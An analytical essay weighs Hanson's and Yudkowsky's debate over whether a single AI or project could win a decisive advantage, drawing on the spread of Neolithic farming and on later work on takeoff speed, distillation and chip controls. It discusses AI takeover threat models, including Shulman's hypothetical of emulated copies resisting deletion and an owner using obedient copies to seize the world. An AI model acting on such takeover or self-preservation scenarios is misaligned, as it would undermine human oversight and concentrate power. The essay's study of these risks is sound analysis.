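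Livestock may have spread more by copying. In *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition in Southern Africa*, Jerardino, Fort and colleagues (2014) concluded that Khoekhoe herding, which involved cattle, sheep and goats but no crops, spread mainly this way. Their case relies on an estimated speed of 1.2 to 3.6 km a year, based on ten sites. In a 2023 chapter, Fort says only that this spread, and that of maize in the Americas, might have been mainly cultural.

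Wheat and barley spread through Iran and the Indus Valley at 0.6–1.3 km a year, then at 1.7–1.9 km a year farther east. People in parts of India already grew their own millets and pulses, and the researchers who measured these speeds suggested that this helped them take up the new crops quickly. If they're right, this supports Hanson's point that competitors copy one another more easily when they already do things in similar ways.

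Fort's review covers twelve large expansions of farming or herding on four continents. It concludes that most moved at about 1 km a year and spread mainly through the movement of farmers and herders (demic diffusion) rather than through other groups copying them. The speed is well supported, but the conclusion about how they spread is less secure outside Europe because it depends heavily on the speed.

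### Was it fifty–fifty?

Hanson's estimate was reasonable when he made it. In 2005, Pinhasi and colleagues listed genetic estimates of the Near Eastern farmers' contribution to Europe ranging from about 20% to 65%. A year after the debate, Fort put the share of cultural diffusion at 40%, close to an even split.

Evidence from Europe no longer supports Hanson's argument. Estimates of how much cultural diffusion contributed to the speed of farming's spread have fallen from 40% to between 0.5% and about 2%. Early farmers supplied more than 75% of ancestry across Neolithic Europe, at least three times the foragers' share, even counting what foragers contributed through intermarriage.

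Other regions are closer to what Hanson had in mind, and some may go well beyond it. Most later farmers in south-west Asia came from the local population, as perhaps did most herders in south-western Africa. A worldwide average might be near one half, but nobody seems to have calculated one, and it would depend on whether regions were weighted by area, by population or equally. If "initial farmers" means the first group anywhere, half is far too high, because people in China, Mexico and the Andes took up farming independently of that group.

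The European result matters most for Hanson's reasoning. Few foragers there copied the farmers or married them, so on his account the first farmers should have come closer to taking over. Their descendants did take most of the land, but they didn't become a single power, and something other than copying and marriage must explain why.

### Descendants without a ruler

A figure such as 93% farmer ancestry combines the descendants of a great many separate villages, so it measures how well farmers did as a class, not whether one group of them won. The wave of advance needs no coordination. Each household has children, some of the children settle a few dozen kilometres away, and after a hundred generations their descendants are on the Atlantic coast. The people there shared much of their ancestry with people in Anatolia, but the two populations had no common government and probably didn't know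 of each other.

A low share of farmer ancestry also wouldn't prove that foragers kept their independence, because a small ruling group can govern a large population for centuries and leave few descendants in it.

The farmers' share did not last either. People with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea later spread across much of Europe and displaced many of the farmers' descendants. Some of these newcomers brought the Bell Beaker culture, named after its pottery, to Britain, where they replaced nearly all of the island's gene pool, as LaPolice and colleagues recount.

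## Why critics think AI would differ from farming

No group of early farmers came to rule the rest, but Hanson's critics doubt that AI would turn out the same way. They think rivals may find a better mind harder to copy than a crop. They also think copies of one AI may keep serving one controller, whereas farming villages split apart. Some also think a small lead would be enough for one AI to win.

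### Farmers or chimpanzees

In a 2011 debate at Jane Street, Hanson grouped humans, farming and industry into one class of "singularities" and compared AI with that class. Yudkowsky objected that this came close to "begging the definitional question", because they were debating whether AI belonged with farming.

His own precedent was the origin of humans. He said that people and chimpanzees separated about five million years ago and still share about 95% of their DNA and nearly the same brain areas, yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. A fairly small change in brain design had left them unable to compete. Farming, by contrast, gave people a new use for the brains they already had, so their neighbours could adopt it.

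In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined a dialogue in which a sceptic is told that humans are about to outpace every other species. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to share the gains, because trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. The other speaker answers that a chimpanzee could not offer enough in return to justify the effort of explaining an idea to it.

In a reply printed below that post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that species boundaries block the transfer of useful genes, so an improvement in early human brains could spread only as those humans multiplied. Among people, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, and he asked what would stop them from spreading between AIs. Yudkowsky answered that the important improvements would be to the AI's own "brainware". Even if AIs traded these improvements with one another,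 humans could not install them in their own brains.

That answer makes a strong case that AIs could outcompete humans, but it doesn't show that one AI would beat the others. If AIs traded improvements among themselves, AIs as a group might displace people without any single AI ruling, much as farmers displaced foragers.

Hanson also explained the chimpanzees' defeat differently. He thought humans won by accumulating insights through culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough supporting traits, such as language and free hands. He also argued that chimpanzees can't hold even simple jobs because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders. This second point is weak, since dogs and horses take orders but still can't do science. The cultural explanation is more plausible, but it may not help him much. Copies of one AI could pass on what they learn far more completely than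 people can, which might give their owner an advantage similar to the one language gave humans.

Yudkowsky complained in 2012 about "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own favourite set of past cases. Hanson replied the next year that he was offering a "useful, if weak" starting estimate, not claiming a hidden law. He wrote that dozens of factors had affected growth over the last few million years, but growth had sped up greatly and stayed fast only three times. He considered an AI's ability to redesign itself one more factor, unlikely to cause a local takeoff unless something distinguished it from the others. He wanted to judge whether anything did by using concepts economists had already tested on real growth.

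Direct evidence should override a weak starting estimate, and economists have tested their concepts almost entirely on economies run by people. Farming and human origins also aren't the only possible comparisons for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as "akin to a separate species".

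### What a rival would have to copy

Yudkowsky had another reason to prefer the comparison with species. AI projects in 2011 mostly wrote their own code and used little of what other projects' systems had learned. He thought the projects looked "a lot like species", which share genes only among their own members.

Hanson answered that researchers behave this way when they build demonstrations. The inventors of the first cars didn't have to fit them to roads or filling stations, but a car industry needs parts that match. He expected a large AI industry to adopt common standards for the same reason, which would make copying easier.

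Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought a mind's power came mostly from its content, the huge number of particular things it knows and can do, and only slightly from its architecture, or general design. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the people and businesses already in it. An AI with a brilliant design but little knowledge would be like the desert city. Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights, certainly not a thousand, and thought a well-designed AI could quickly take the content it needed from the internet.

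Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Today's language models get much of their ability from enormous amounts of text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But they absorbed that text in bulk through a general learning method, much as Yudkowsky expected. Douglas Lenat's Cyc, the project Hanson had praised for its content, did not become the basis of modern AI. More important to the question of a single winner, developers now share far more than species do, because the basic designs and much of the text are public.

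Companies can still keep their latest methods secret. A commenter on Hanson's original outside-view post in June 2008 argued that farming and industry are hard to hide and easy to work out from their results, but that code is extremely difficult to copy when a company keeps it on its own server. An AI company's customers see only its answers, so they cannot observe its methods as foragers could observe their neighbours' farming.

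Hanson thought that firms generally leak secrets. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that departing staff will take secrets with them, because it also gains from staff who leave its rivals. Yudkowsky replied that anyone willing to spend more could keep secrets, as the National Security Agency did. Hanson thought leaks would keep most leads small, since a team with thirty insights that others lack will usually be missing thirty of theirs. He accepted that if only one insight mattered, one team might well have it alone.

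### Copies that obey

Hanson made a larger concession about brain emulation. He told the 2011 audience that an emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person and its makers can copy it. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once, but he thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive.

Carl Shulman, one of the guest authors in the 2008 debate, had worked out what such a team could do. He measured its knowledge, *s*, in researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. The team has *h* units of hardware, and each unit can run *e* emulated researchers. Knowledge then grows at the rate

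ds/dt = h × e(s)

The number e depends on s because better knowledge reduces the computing power each emulation needs. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at a steady rate, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. If e rises faster than that, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it rises more slowly, growth slows. Shulman argued that a project employing thousands of people could run millions of emulated researchers once a government gave it a large share of the country's server farms. This sudden increase in hardware, h, might start an explosion even where progress had been slowing.

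Hanson called this a confusion about costs. A team that uses its emulations for research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out, so its research is no cheaper than anyone else's. His argument holds for a few copies, which the team could rent out at the going wage, but it is weaker for millions, because renting out that many would drive the wage down.

In a second post, Shulman asked why copied emulations would obey their owners. He imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, whose skills become obsolete when a new programming language arrives. Their owner plans to delete them and run copies of Bob, who knows the new language. The owners of emulations may lose everything if the Alices can resist. But if owners can make millions of copies accept deletion, one owner could use an equally obedient population to take over the world.

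Hanson had argued that the first emulations would be copies of people whom companies chose for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He noted that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also expected changing human nature to take time.

Hanson's answer is much less reassuring for AI that starts without a human personality. Developers train their models to follow instructions, though imperfectly, and can run the same model on thousands of machines. A company's copies needn't drift apart as farming villages did. This is the most important difference from farming if foragers copying their neighbors played only a small part in farming's spread across Europe, as ancient DNA suggests.

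### Winning with a small lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project's chance of a decisive strategic advantage depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Leaders in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. Such a lead would probably be decisive if the takeoff lasted days or weeks, but if it lasted decades, several projects would probably develop side by side. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not use that time to take over the world, but Bostrom thought an AI might have fewer scruples and less fear of failure than a human government.

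Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extended the argument to gradual takeoffs in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019). When technology advances faster, a lead of the same number of months puts the leader further ahead. If progress became ten times as fast, a one-year lead would equal a ten-year lead at the old pace. The leader could also keep its own discoveries secret while using whatever its rivals published.

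In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that modest advantages in weapons and experience, along with skill at exploiting local divisions, had let small groups take over large regions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade. Smallpox helped greatly in the Americas, and Cortés needed many thousands of local allies. But Spain ended up ruling those allies, which is a difficulty for Hanson's argument too.

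Tom Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, makes an economic version of this argument. It depends on whether growth keeps accelerating. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does six months late. If both economies double at a steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if the leader's first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on, the leader is twice the follower's size after 18 months. Just over five months later, the leader has grown 32-fold since the start and the follower less than fourfold, so the leader is almost nine times as large.

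The leader gets this far ahead without attacking anyone or lengthening its six-month lead. But growth must keep accelerating for long enough, and limited natural resources or the time needed to build factories might prevent that. In Hanson's scheme, growth jumps to a new rate and stays there, so the ratio would stop rising.

At the end of the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky mentioned a version of the small-lead argument, Shulman's view that whoever had emulations 10% faster than anyone else's would soon control the market. Hanson replied that it is hard to take over everything because products and firms can be better in so many ways, and even being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage. Yudkowsky then cited a study in which factories' productivity differed by a factor of five and the least productive still took ten years to close. He conceded Hanson's point "in real life, but only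 because the market is inefficient".

The reply fits commerce better than war or politics, where a government with a useful lead can act against its rivals before they fail economically. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson warns that AI may concentrate global power in a way that undermines political institutions, and he thinks the leading nations most need to be cautious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists mechanisms that concentrate power as a challenge separate from AI takeover.

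### Hanson's view since 2019

Hanson has barely changed his view on whether one AI could take over. In September 2019 he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that a local takeoff was possible but that many people overestimated its probability. His argument by then centred on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. He said that citations to research papers are about equally lumpy in every academic field, with the few most-cited papers accounting for a fairly small share of the total, and that locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

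Hanson also said he might change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, especially evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

In 2008, Hanson projected a transition of a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his 2023 restatement, in which he expected a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. The longer transition gives rivals more time to catch up. He added that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, so a technology that is all three must be rarer still.

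In a March 2023 podcast, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson pointed out that firms are already "superintelligences" of a kind and improve only slowly. His host, Richard Hanania, reported in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson thought a fast takeoff was highly unlikely to end the world.

Hanson's timeline has held up much worse. In 2019 he thought AI was probably at least a century away and saw nothing that set the current boom apart from earlier ones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about twice the previous estimate. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's group expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Hanson's error about dates doesn't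 refute his argument about who wins, but it counts against his method, because he used the same outside view for both. His 2023 restatement of the argument also predates AI's current abilities.

### Do advances reach rivals?

Developers now copy one another on a large scale. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest public American models. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's code or parameters, so guarding them doesn't prevent it.

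In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In November, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cited an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

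Even on the lower estimate, a weaker model can gain some of a stronger one's abilities through distillation, which answers much of Hanson's question about what would stop AIs from copying one another.

But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, and the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. The gap may widen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Without access, rivals can't distil these models, but the pause also gives them time to catch up by other means.

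Hardware is a second barrier, with no close parallel in farming. A forager needed only seed and some land to start farming, but an AI developer needs advanced chips, which governments can withhold. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using such centres overseas to get around import controls. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

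AI is also speeding up its developers' own research, which is the feedback Yudkowsky worried about. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They still often fail at harder tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that when two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, they achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain. According to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek warns that a growth explosion could follow within three years if AI automates the whole research process.

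Whether a lag of some months is long depends on how much changes in that time. Hanson said in 2011 that in an economy that doubles every month, "a year is a long time". The table shows how much would change during a lag of six months, chosen for illustration. Its figure for algorithms comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho and colleagues estimated that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

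| What is doubling | Doubling time | Doublings in a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| World economy at the industrial rate | 15 years | 0.03 |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 4.6 months | 1.3 |
| World economy at Hanson's slower 2008 projection | 1 month | 6 |
| World economy at his faster projection | 1 week | 26 |

At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a follower six months behind is little more than one doubling behind, which supports Hanson's argument. But if the leader's economy doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, the leader would reach 64 times its starting size before the follower began to grow. For the follower to stay close, copying would have to get faster too. Distillation probably could, since AI can do much of the work, but a country without enough chips would still have to build the factories to make them.
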